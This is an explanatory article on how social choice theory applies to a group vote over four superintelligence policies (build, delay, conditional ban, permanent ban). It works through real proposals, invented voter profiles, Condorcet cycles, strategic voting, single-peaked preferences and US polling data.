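# Voting on superintelligence: how a group choice among build, delay, conditional and never could go wrong

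## The four options and what a stable choice would mean

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several leading AI companies have made it their stated goal. Governments, campaigners and companies disagree about what to do, and most of their proposals come close to one of four courses:

- Build: development of superintelligence goes ahead with no special barrier.
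- Delay: governments halt development for a fixed period, then put the question again.
- Conditional: governments forbid development until some body judges that stated conditions hold, and then allow it.
- Never: governments forbid development with no end date and no condition for lifting the ban.

No one has put these four options to a vote of the world's people or states. Social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences are combined into one decision, offers a way to work out what could happen if someone did. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) traces the field to the Marquis de Condorcet's work of 1785 and its modern form to Kenneth Arrow's of 1951. Much of the field concerns cases in which every voter has a clear view and the count is honest, but the outcome still depends on the counting method.

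Most work on social choice and AI is about whose values an AI system should follow rather than whether to build it. Baum, for example, examines proposals to have an AI act on society's ethical views. He objects that society has no single aggregate view until a designer has decided who counts, how to learn their views and how to combine them.

Two papers come nearer to the question of permission. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat authorisation as the first point at which the public could control an AI system, and they mention a yes/no vote before development begins. They concentrate, though, on something closer to Conditional, where the people affected agree beforehand on the thresholds that a finished system must meet, and their example is software that filters job applications. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where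 Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask which of a set of options society should consent to. Their method can return several permitted options or none, and leaves the final choice to a later stage. Neither paper works through a choice among Build, Delay, Conditional and Never.

### The proposals behind the options

Build is the course the world is on. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a scenario close to the present one, called "Light-Touch", in which private companies develop AI and governments interfere little. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt, and they consider this scenario extremely unsafe. They also list its attractions, including fast economic benefits and its being the default. The United States has since set up voluntary reviews of AI models before release, as Andrea Miotti of the campaign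 group ControlAI recounts in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. These reviews do not restrict development.

Some people who want to build superintelligence also worry a good deal about safety. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* argues for a version that serves human ends, and concedes that people would have to contain and align it "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity". *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, by a critic of prohibition writing in Persuasion, argues more generally that an AI that could help someone design a deadly virus could also help others develop the vaccine, and that a ban would rule out both uses. That argument is weaker against a narrow ban. Most advocates of prohibition would still allow medical and scientific AI, so the critic would also have to argue that developing the vaccine requires superintelligence.

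The most detailed text for a long halt is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used to train a model) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so companies had already exceeded the limit by 2025. The coalition would also track AI chips, confine large clusters of them to monitored facilities and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last "potentially decades" and acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

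The best-known Conditional proposal is the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published it on October 22, 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions are met: scientists must broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably", and there must be "strong public buy-in". It has gathered more than 71,000 signatures. Early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

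Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont is a prominent advocate of the "never" option. In September 2026 he called for "a permanent BAN on superintelligence" in a post that NDTV quoted in *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). The summary of his bill with Representative Greg Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no end date for the ban and no condition for lifting it, and it includes prison terms of up to 20 years. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

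A voter's ranking of the four options reflects forecasts as well as values. Stop AI, a civil resistance group, gives one reason to prefer Never to Conditional. It argues that no experiment could show that a system smarter than all of humanity will stay safe forever, and "therefore, it should never be built". If that is right, an honest judge would never find the conditions met, and Conditional would have the same result as Never. A voter who accepts this argument and still ranks Never above Conditional presumably fears that the judge will be mistaken or under pressure. A voter who expects proof of safety within two years would see Conditional as Build with a short wait.

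### Where real proposals blur the lines

The draft treaty shows the problem most clearly. It would hold back development for decades, which sounds like Delay, but the halt would end when superintelligence can be developed safely, which is a condition. Barnett and Scher's proposed halt would likewise last until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. A pure Delay would end on a set date regardless of what anyone had learned by then, so both are strictly Conditional proposals whose backers expect a long wait.

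Even the proposal closest to a pure Delay included a condition. In March 2023, an open letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also called for later, more powerful systems to be developed only once people were confident that their effects would be positive and their risks manageable (Fortune, 2023). The companies did not pause (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"*, 2025).

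Supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence describe it in incompatible ways. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" in a comment in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's press release. Another signatory, writing for Stuff, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The British peer Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, describes it as a call for a pause until the conditions hold. The wording is compatible with all three descriptions. "Not lifted before" sets minimum conditions for lifting the prohibition but does not commit anyone to lifting it once both are met. People who want superintelligence never to exist and people who hope for it within ten years could therefore both sign in good conscience.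 We can infer from the signatures that many people prefer some kind of prohibition to Build, but very little about how they would rank Delay, Conditional and Never.

The Sanders–Casar bill combines three of the options. It permanently bans superintelligence, pauses other advanced AI until a new federal agency is running and has set safety rules, and then requires approval for each advanced system before deployment. One of the bill's supporters, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, gave a time-limited reason for the permanent ban, telling the Associated Press that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

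The bill also defines superintelligence more broadly than the Statement. It covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, while the Statement's definition covers systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all tasks. A machine about as capable as a competent person in most fields would meet the bill's definition but not the Statement's. So two voters who both rank Never first might want to forbid different machines.

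A vote needs more precisely defined options than these. The four definitions at the start provide them, but they leave out mixed packages that real legislators may prefer.

### Rankings and pairwise majorities

A ranking is one voter's list of the options from best to worst, and a profile is the list of all the voters' rankings. Take three invented voters:

- Ines ranks Build, Delay, Conditional, Never.
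- Omar ranks Conditional, Delay, Never, Build.
- Ruth ranks Never, Conditional, Delay, Build.

If each voter names only a favourite, Build, Conditional and Never get one vote apiece, and the tie doesn't show which option the group prefers. The voters' full rankings hold more information, because they also show how each voter would choose between any two of the options. Four options make six pairs, and the pairwise majority for each pair is the result when every voter backs the option he or she ranks higher.

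| Pair | Winner | Who backs the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional and Build | Conditional, 2–1 | Omar, Ruth |
| Conditional and Delay | Conditional, 2–1 | Omar, Ruth |
| Conditional and Never | Conditional, 2–1 | Ines, Omar |
| Delay and Build | Delay, 2–1 | Omar, Ruth |
| Delay and Never | Delay, 2–1 | Ines, Omar |
| Never and Build | Never, 2–1 | Omar, Ruth |

Conditional beats every other option and is therefore the Condorcet winner. Among the remaining options, Delay beats Never and Build, and Never beats Build. In some other profiles, the majorities form a cycle and no option beats all the others.

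Build is currently the status quo, the option that stays in force if no proposal passes. This gives it an advantage that the table doesn't show. Build loses all three of its contests, but it would remain in force if Omar and Ruth couldn't agree on a replacement. Hardin's press release cites an American poll in which only 5% of respondents supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute published that figure as part of its campaign, which is a reason for some caution, but even an option with so little support can last for years while its opponents are divided. A treaty prohibiting development would reverse the advantage, because the prohibition would then stay in force if no proposal passed.

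Ines, Omar and Ruth could be citizens, members of a legislature or whole states. The Statement's demand for public buy-in suggests that the voters are people. The draft treaty gives the decision to states, at first through an Executive Council of only two members, the United States and China. If such a council decided by majority, every disagreement would be a tie and the status quo would stand. Baum calls the question of who counts "standing", and observes that a vote cannot settle it from scratch, because someone must first decide who takes part in that vote. The arithmetic of majorities is the same for people and states, provided each voter has one vote, but what a decision can achieve depends on who makes it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

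### Five senses of a stable result

A "stable" decision on superintelligence could mean at least five things, and a decision can be stable in one sense but fragile in another.

In the most direct sense, a choice is stable if no majority prefers another option to it. With the three invented voters, Conditional passes this test and Delay fails it, because Omar and Ruth both prefer Conditional to Delay. When the number of voters is odd and nobody ranks two options as equal, only a Condorcet winner can pass, so a group without one cannot make a stable choice in this sense.

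A result can also be stable in the sense that the order of votes doesn't affect it. Suppose a chair puts two options to a vote, drops the loser, and matches the winner against the next option until only one remains. If everyone votes by their true rankings, Conditional wins in any order because it beats every other option. Now suppose the chair puts each restriction to a yes/no vote against Build, the status quo, and stops at the first that passes. Delay, Conditional and Never all beat Build by 2–1, so whichever comes first is adopted. The chair can therefore choose any of the three outcomes, even though the rankings are unchanged and contain no circle.

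Third, the result should not depend on which other options are on the list. Counting only first choices fails this test. With all four options on the ballot, the three voters produce a three-way tie. If Never is removed, Ruth's vote moves to Conditional, which wins 2–1, although nobody has changed their mind about Conditional or Build. To rule this out completely, a rule must judge each option without regard to the rest. Dong and colleagues prove that, in their setting, any such rule that also meets some mild fairness conditions must be a threshold rule, which approves every option that at least a fixed share of voters find acceptable. Such a rule may approve both Build and Never, or nothing at all.

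A fourth kind of stability requires that no voter can gain by misreporting a ranking. Suppose the group adopts the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise keeps the status quo, under which development continues. Ines wants Build, but if she reports her true ranking, she gets Conditional, her third choice. She instead claims to prefer Never to Conditional and changes nothing else. Now Never beats Conditional with the votes of Ines and Ruth, Conditional still beats Delay, and Delay still beats Never. No option beats all the others, so development continues and Ines gets her first choice. There was a Condorcet winner under her true ranking, so the first kind of stability does not prevent this manipulation.

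Finally, a result can be stable in the sense that it would survive a later vote. The first test checks only whether a majority is unhappy with the result under today's rankings, but voters may change their rankings as they learn more. If several quiet years persuaded Omar to put Build first, he and Ines would form a majority for Build over everything else, and Conditional would lose even though nobody had miscounted or lied. Delay includes a second vote, so anyone ranking it has to guess how that vote would go. A less welcome possibility is that a result lasts because nobody can reverse it. If Build led to a superintelligence that people could not switch off, a later majority for Never could not undo the choice.

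## How majorities could go in a circle

Ines, Omar and Ruth had a Condorcet winner. Other groups have none, even when each member's ranking makes sense on its own. Consider an invented electorate of 100 voters, whose group sizes are chosen for illustration and are not estimates of real opinion:

| Voters (invented) | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Build | Conditional | Delay | Never |
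| 31 | Conditional | Delay | Never | Build |
| 33 | Never | Build | Conditional | Delay |

Build beats Conditional by 69 to 31, because the 33 who would most like a permanent ban put Build second. The full set of pairwise majorities is:

| Pair | Winner | Who backs the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Build and Conditional | Build, 69–31 | the 36 and the 33 |
| Build and Delay | Build, 69–31 | the 36 and the 33 |
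| Conditional and Delay | Conditional, 100–0 | everyone |
| Conditional and Never | Conditional, 67–33 | the 36 and the 31 |
| Delay and Never | Delay, 67–33 | the 36 and the 31 |
| Never and Build | Never, 64–36 | the 31 and the 33 |

Build beats Conditional, Conditional beats Never, and Never beats Build. Every option loses to at least one other, so there is no Condorcet winner. Whichever option the group adopts, at least 64 voters would prefer the same alternative.

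All 100 voters prefer Conditional to Delay, but a series of majority votes could still take the group from Conditional to Delay. The group could move from Conditional to Build with 69 votes, from Build to Never with 64, and from Never to Delay with 67. Whether that happens depends on the order of the votes.

Social choice theorists call such a circle Condorcet's paradox. A consistent voter who prefers Build to Conditional and Conditional to Never will also prefer Build to Never. Majorities can break this rule because each one is made up of different people. In the invented electorate, every voter agrees with two of the three majority preferences (Build over Conditional, Conditional over Never, and Never over Build) and is outvoted on the third. The three majorities (69, 67 and 64) therefore add up to 200 votes. This is the most that 100 voters can give to a circle of three options, because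 no consistent voter can agree with all three preferences. The smallest majority in such a circle can't exceed 66, so the invented circle, at 64, is almost as strong as possible.

### What it takes to break the circle

Let *a* be the number of voters who rank Build first, *b* the number who rank Conditional first and *c* the number who rank Never first, with the full rankings as in the first table. Then:

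- Build beats Conditional if *a* + *c* > *b*.
- Conditional beats Never if *a* + *b* > *c*.
- Never beats Build if *b* + *c* > *a*.

Each line holds exactly when the group on the losing side is smaller than half the electorate, so the circle appears whenever all three groups are below half. If one group is larger than half, its favourite beats every other option and there is no circle. Build has 36 supporters and would need 15 more to pass half, so a modest change in the size of the groups would not remove the circle.

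The circle depends more on how the 33 voters who want a permanent ban rank their lower choices. If they all ranked Build last, as one might expect, Conditional would beat Build by 64 to 36 and would be the Condorcet winner. The circle remains only if at least 15 of the 33 prefer Build to Conditional, which gives Build at least 51 votes.

### Why someone might put Build first

Much of the case for the 36 comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people alive now, and compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life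 expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

Most of that tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33% by the same calculation. A voter who cares about future generations might also accept far less risk. Bostrom leaves that perspective for later work, but he notes his earlier finding that it can justify even very long delays if they make extinction less likely.

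In his later models, a launch can be delayed while safety research reduces the danger. The best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and research is slow. He expects research to progress fastest once researchers have the actual system to study, so in many scenarios the best course is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

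That plan doesn't fit neatly under Build, because a binding pause before deployment is a barrier. If the pause ends when tests go well, the plan resembles a Conditional policy that starts late. Someone who shares Bostrom's reasoning would rank Build first only if they trusted developers to pause voluntarily, or feared that a legal barrier would last too long. Bostrom says his models do not on their own imply particular policies.

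He gives a clearer reason to prefer Conditional to Delay. In one model, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is. Researchers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%, and it fails with a probability equal to the remaining risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. A fixed delay does not allow this adjustment. The advantage disappears if decision-makers ignore the results.

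This group ranks Never last because it gives up all the benefits. In Bostrom's basic timing model, never launching is best only when the initial risk is extremely high and safety barely improves. He also warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, which gives the 36 a reason to rank Delay low too.

### Why someone might put Build last

The 31 think that a safe superintelligence would be worth having and that an uncontrolled one would be the worst outcome. Their first choice is the conditional option, which is close to the Statement on Superintelligence. Their second is a fixed delay, which would give them more time and a second vote. They would accept a permanent ban to avoid an open race.

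Some well-known advocates of a ban may belong in this group. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, propose a treaty with no end date. But Bostrom thinks they favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. If he is right, their first choice is a strict form of Conditional.

States also worry that a rival will carry on if they pause. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to ask when a state would still want to pause. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth less, down to 0 if the winner takes everything. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that subtracts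 *C* from each state's payoff.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give two thresholds. If *C* is above about 1.6, a state does better to pause when its rival also pauses. If *C* is above about 8.9, it does better to pause even when its rival races. Between those values, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other.

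The pause in this model is less drastic than a "moratorium" sounds, because when both states pause, one of them still wins safely. The model shows why a state might prefer something like Conditional to Build, but it offers little guidance on Never. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe losing control would be very harmful, though most of the government actions they cite date from 2023 and 2024.

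### The voters who dislike half-measures

The 33 are the hardest group to explain, because they want a permanent ban but prefer open development to a conditional ban. The same game provides one possible reason. If *C* is 3 and the other assumptions stay as above, a mutual pause is worth 0.50 to each state, a mutual race about −0.03, and pausing alone about −0.19. Such a state prefers a mutual pause to a mutual race, and a mutual race to pausing alone. Voters would have a similar ranking if they expected everyone to observe a permanent ban but some to evade the weaker restrictions.

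Bostrom lists several ways a pause could do harm, some of which apply mainly to temporary pauses. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so ending it could bring a sudden jump that is more dangerous than steady progress. A pause that came too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to accept another. Badly designed rules could add paperwork without reducing the risks.

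A voter who fears concentrated power could also arrive at this ranking. Bostrom warns that a national security exemption could push AI work into the military and raise the risk of a coup. Such a voter might rank Never first because nobody would have superintelligence, and Build second because several competitors might have it. Conditional could leave it with a few licensed developers. Delay could give a secret military programme time to get ahead, and would end on its set date regardless of what had happened.

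Many of the harms on Bostrom's list, such as covert programmes, accusations of cheating and an oppressive enforcement system, could be at least as bad under a permanent ban, which weakens these arguments. The 33 need some reason to think that Never would be easier to enforce. Perhaps companies with no prospect of permission would disband their research teams, but would keep them ready under Conditional. Even so, a voter who wants a ban because superintelligence might kill everyone takes a large gamble by ranking Build second. The gamble makes sense mainly for someone who expects Conditional to lead to the same machine, with a false assurance that it is safe.

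None of these writers defends the whole ranking. Bostrom's models give little support to Never. Stop AI's argument puts Never first but doesn't settle whether Build or Conditional should come second. The Sanders–Casar bill combines its ban with an approval system for other advanced AI, which suggests its sponsors see some value in conditions.

Polling also gives reason to doubt that the third group is large. Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of Americans said that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Taken at face value, this means that most Americans prefer Conditional to Build, whereas only 31 of the 100 invented voters do. But some respondents who want a permanent ban may have agreed because the statement sounded close to one, so the poll doesn't rule out the third group.

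### The chance of a circle under random rankings

Theorists often estimate the frequency of circles by assuming an "impartial culture", in which each voter is independently and equally likely to hold any ranking. With three voters and three options, the first voter can have any ranking, say A, B, C. A circle then requires one of the others to have B, C, A and the other to have C, A, B. This happens in 2 of the 36 equally likely combinations of their rankings, or about 5.6% of the time.

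In a large electorate choosing among three options, each option has an even chance of beating each rival. If its two contests were independent, it would win both a quarter of the time. But a voter who ranks it first supports it in both contests, and a voter who ranks it last opposes it in both. This gives the contests a correlation of 1/3 and raises the chance of winning both to about 30.4%. Each of the three options has this chance, and only one can beat both rivals, so a Condorcet winner exists about 91.2% of the time.

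Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, give the exact formulas for the probability of a Condorcet winner as the number of voters grows:

- Three options: 3/4 + (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.912
- Four options: 1/2 + (3/π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.825

The chance of having no Condorcet winner is about 8.8% with three options and 17.5% with four. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari prove that a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of options increases. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) finds that the large-electorate figure for three options is already very accurate for modest odd numbers of voters. With an even number, ties make a Condorcet winner noticeably less likely.

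*On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) proves that a Condorcet winner is least likely when each voter draws with equal probability from the rotations of a single ranking, which are the rankings made by repeatedly moving the top option to the bottom. William Gehrlein, a leading researcher on the paradox, had argued that random rankings were the worst case. The rotations of Build, Conditional, Delay, Never are the three rankings in the invented electorate plus Delay, Never, Build, Conditional. If 101 voters drew at random from all four, the chance of a Condorcet winner would be below one in a million by Sauermann's formula. The 17.5% figure is thus neither a forecast nor an upper limit, because the chance of having no Condorcet winner depends on which rankings people actually hold.

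### How often circles occur in practice

In real elections, circles seem to be much rarer. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, examined surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries. They converted more than 420,000 respondents' ratings of parties or candidates, given on an 11-point scale, into rankings. They found a Condorcet winner in all 212 parliamentary elections and in 40 of the 41 presidential elections. The exception, Peru in 2011, also had a Condorcet winner when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters.

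Earlier researchers reported a higher rate, with 25 circles in 265 elections of many kinds, or about 9%. That rate may be too high, because people are more likely to write about an election if it contains a circle. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) reports a circle in a poll on whom Danish voters wanted as prime minister. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, three candidates formed a circle in which one of the majorities was only 11,370 to 11,322.

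The rates are low partly because real contests are seldom perfectly balanced. Under impartial culture, every pair of options is evenly matched however many people vote, so chance decides each contest. If voters share even a slight tendency towards a common ranking, chance matters less as more people vote. Caizergues and colleagues describe a standard model of this kind, in which the probability that the commonly favoured option is the Condorcet winner approaches 1.

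Ideology also gives rankings a shared structure. Barbaro and Kurella found that people gave lower ratings to parties further from them on a left–right scale and seldom ranked centrist parties last. Circles were almost absent even though, in about half of the elections, Barbaro and Kurella needed three underlying dimensions rather than a single left–right line to describe the ratings.

Their Dutch example from 2017 shows why even close contests rarely produce a circle. Among 938 respondents, the centre-left D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results while leaving D66's win over GroenLinks intact would have created a circle, but it would have required extra respondents who ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last. Only about 5% of the sample had that ranking, so a random batch of new respondents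 would almost never consist entirely of such people.

Chance is more likely to produce a circle in a small group. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found circles in 17% of its non-political polls with at least 10 votes, but in only 1.2% of those with at least 300. A vote among a few dozen states could therefore be more likely to go in a circle than a referendum of millions, unless the states fell into blocs with similar rankings.

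These rates may not carry over well to superintelligence. The surveys covered parties and politicians, and voters could place most of them from left to right. A third of the invented voters rank Conditional below both Build and Never, even though it looks like a compromise between them. In the Dutch case, fewer than 20% of respondents ranked D66 last among the three parties. A share that small could still allow a circle over superintelligence. With the other invented voters unchanged, 15 people out of 100 who prefer both extremes to Conditional would be enough.

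## Whether the options lie on one line from permissive to restrictive

Majority preferences often don't form a circle because voters see the options as more or less of the same thing. Build and Never look like the ends of a line from permissive to restrictive, with Delay and Conditional somewhere between them. Rankings are single-peaked if every voter has a favourite on that line and likes the options on each side of it less the further away they are. A curve showing how much a voter likes each option along the line then has one peak and no valleys, as *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) illustrates.

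Voters whose rankings fit the same line can still disagree a lot. On the line Build, Delay, Conditional, Never, a voter whose favourite is Delay may put either Build or Conditional second, but can't put Never above Conditional. Four options can be ranked in 24 ways, and eight of those rankings fit any given line. All the voters' rankings must fit the same line, because any single ranking fits a line that lists the options in that voter's order.

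Three options fit on one line only if no voter ranks the middle one last. The rankings of the 100 invented voters don't fit on any line, because each of Build, Conditional and Never comes last of the three for one of the groups.

### Why the median voter's favourite wins

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that single-peaked rankings rule out majority cycles. If the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite also beats every other option. The proof takes four steps:

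1. Line the voters up by their favourites, from the most permissive to the most restrictive. Call the middle voter's favourite M.
2. Compare M with any stricter option, X. The middle voter and everyone on the permissive side have favourites at M or looser than M.
3. For each of these voters, M is either the favourite or lies between the favourite and X. They all prefer M to X, and they make up more than half of the electorate.
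4. The same argument from the restrictive side shows that M beats any looser option.

The other options can't form a circle either. Without M, the rankings of the remaining options are still single-peaked, so those options have a winner too. Removing each winner in turn puts all the options in a consistent order.

The rankings of Ines, Omar and Ruth, the first three invented voters, fit the line Build, Delay, Conditional, Never. Omar is in the middle, which explains why his favourite, Conditional, beat every other option. Two more invented voters now join them. Tom has the same ranking as Ines, with Build first, and Leila ranks Delay, Conditional, Build, Never. The five favourites in order along the line are Build, Build, Delay, Conditional and Never, so Leila is now the median voter. Her favourite, Delay, beats Build 3–2 with the votes of Leila, Omar and Ruth, Conditional 3–2 with those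 of Ines, Tom and Leila, and Never 4–1.

Only Leila put Delay first. A count of first choices would have elected Build, although a majority prefers Delay to Build. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) describes the median choice as an attractive "compromise". The compromise is between positions on a line, and it ignores how strongly anyone feels. If Ruth thought that every option except Never would end in disaster, her vote would count the same as a vote from someone with a mild preference.

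With an even number of voters, two are in the middle. If they share a favourite, it still beats every other option, but if their favourites differ, those two options may tie.

### Where the median American might stand

The 64% figure for Americans who oppose developing superintelligence before it is safe comes from a survey that gives a rough idea of where a real median might fall. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports interviews with 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" that closely matches the Statement on Superintelligence's definition. Bryson Gillette then sorted their views on how such AI should be developed into three groups: "not bought in", "ambiguous" and "bought in". The first group combines two answers, which Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor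 call for superintelligence ban* reports separately.

| Position on superhuman AI | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% | 64% |
| Ambiguous | 16% | 80% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 16% | 96% |

The first two answers correspond closely to Never and Conditional, and the last is close to Build. Half of the 96% is 48%, so if the options lie on a single line, the median respondent is in the Conditional group. This would remain true whether the ambiguous respondents all really favoured Build or all really favoured Never. In the second case, though, the Never group would grow to 46%, and the survey's margin of error of 2.2 points could close the two-point gap to half.

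The median answer is also Conditional for what Bryson Gillette calls "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems about as capable as skilled professionals: 17% answered never and 40% wanted a halt until it was proven safe and controllable. So the median seems to stay the same whether a law uses the Statement on Superintelligence's narrow definition or one closer to the Sanders–Casar bill's.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) shows that the 5% cited in Hardin's press release as supporting the status quo were respondents who wanted development "as quickly as possible". About another 11% accepted development through normal business processes, which describes the status quo at least as well. The combined 16% is therefore a better estimate of support for Build.

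### What first choices leave out

The median result applies only if respondents' full rankings are single-peaked, but each respondent gave only one answer. The survey therefore can't show whether the people who answered Never would prefer Conditional to Build. We can still calculate how many of them would have to prefer Build for Conditional to lose.

Build needs more than 48 of the 96 percentage points in the table to beat Conditional, and it starts with 16. The never and ambiguous groups together make up 46 points, so Build would need more than 32 of those, or about 70%. The other 4% of respondents could move this threshold to between 65% and 74%, depending on which option they preferred.

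Whether Build beats Conditional depends heavily on the ambiguous group. If that group split evenly, Build would need more than 80% of those who answered never to prefer it to Conditional. If the whole ambiguous group preferred Build, just over 53% would be enough. If the whole group preferred Conditional, Build would lose even with the support of everyone who answered never.

The other two majorities in a circle of Build, Conditional and Never would be easier to reach. Conditional would beat Never if the people who accept development preferred a conditional ban to a permanent one, since the two groups make up 50 of the 96 points. Never would beat Build with the support of a little over a third of the conditional and ambiguous respondents. A circle would therefore depend mainly on Build beating Conditional.

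Conditional looks unlikely to lose to Build. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports a poll of 1,004 likely voters in which 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, and only 9% disagreed. Someone who agrees with that presumably prefers Conditional to Build, whatever their first choice. The institute campaigns for this policy, and respondents rated the statement on its own, so some of the agreement may be shallow. Even so, Conditional would lose only if a good part of the 69% preferred Build.

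Full rankings would show whether the options lie on one line, but pollsters more often ask simpler questions. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue last updated in January 2024, covers 45 surveys. Many of its questions ask people to support or oppose one policy, or to choose one answer from a few. Such questions can measure support for an option without showing what its supporters would accept instead.

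Bryson Gillette's main question also left out Delay. Some of the 34% who chose the conditional answer might have preferred a fixed halt followed by a new decision, and so might some of the ambiguous respondents. If all four options were offered, the median could fall on either Delay or Conditional. It is also unclear which of these two is more permissive.

### Whether Delay is stricter than Conditional

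Suppose that Delay means a five-year halt. Someone who expects researchers to prove superintelligence safe within two years would see Delay as the stricter option. Someone who accepts Stop AI's argument that no experiment could prove it safe would see Conditional as much stricter, because it would never end. These two people would draw different lines:

- Build, Conditional, Delay, Never
- Build, Delay, Conditional, Never

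This disagreement is enough to produce a circle, even if every voter thinks only about how restrictive the options are. Take three invented voters:

- Maya expects an early proof of safety and wants as little restriction as possible. She ranks Build, Conditional, Delay, Never.
- Jonas wants a short pause but expects that the conditions would never be met. He ranks Delay, Build, Conditional, Never.
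- Omar, as before, ranks Conditional, Delay, Never, Build.

Maya and Jonas prefer Build to Conditional. Maya and Omar prefer Conditional to Delay. Omar and Jonas prefer Delay to Build, which completes the circle. Unlike the 33 ban-or-build voters, none of the three ranks both extremes above a middle option. Maya's ranking fits the first line, Jonas's fits the second and Omar's fits both. Maya and Jonas differ partly in what they want, but the circle arises because they also make different forecasts about safety research.

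Both lines have Conditional between Build and Never, so if the ballot offered only those three options, Maya and Jonas would agree on their order and the median result would apply again. With Delay included, the drafters could make the order clearer by giving Conditional a minimum term as long as the delay. Most people would then see Conditional as stricter than Delay, since it would require a further test after the five years. A voter who expected the vote after Delay to produce a permanent ban might still see Delay as stricter.

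Polls sometimes combine the two ideas. In an online Live Science reader poll, reported in *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, 30% of 1,787 respondents chose to delay AI's advance until people had developed proper safeguards. Readers chose whether to take part, so the percentage is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. Some of that 30% may have been thinking of a delay of a few years and others of several decades, but they would all have given the same answer.

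### When the choice involves several issues

Rankings are likely to be single-peaked when voters care most about where the options fall on the line. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) gives the example of an election in which voters care mainly about how close each candidate is to their own left–right position. If they also care about how friendly the candidates seem, their rankings may no longer be single-peaked.

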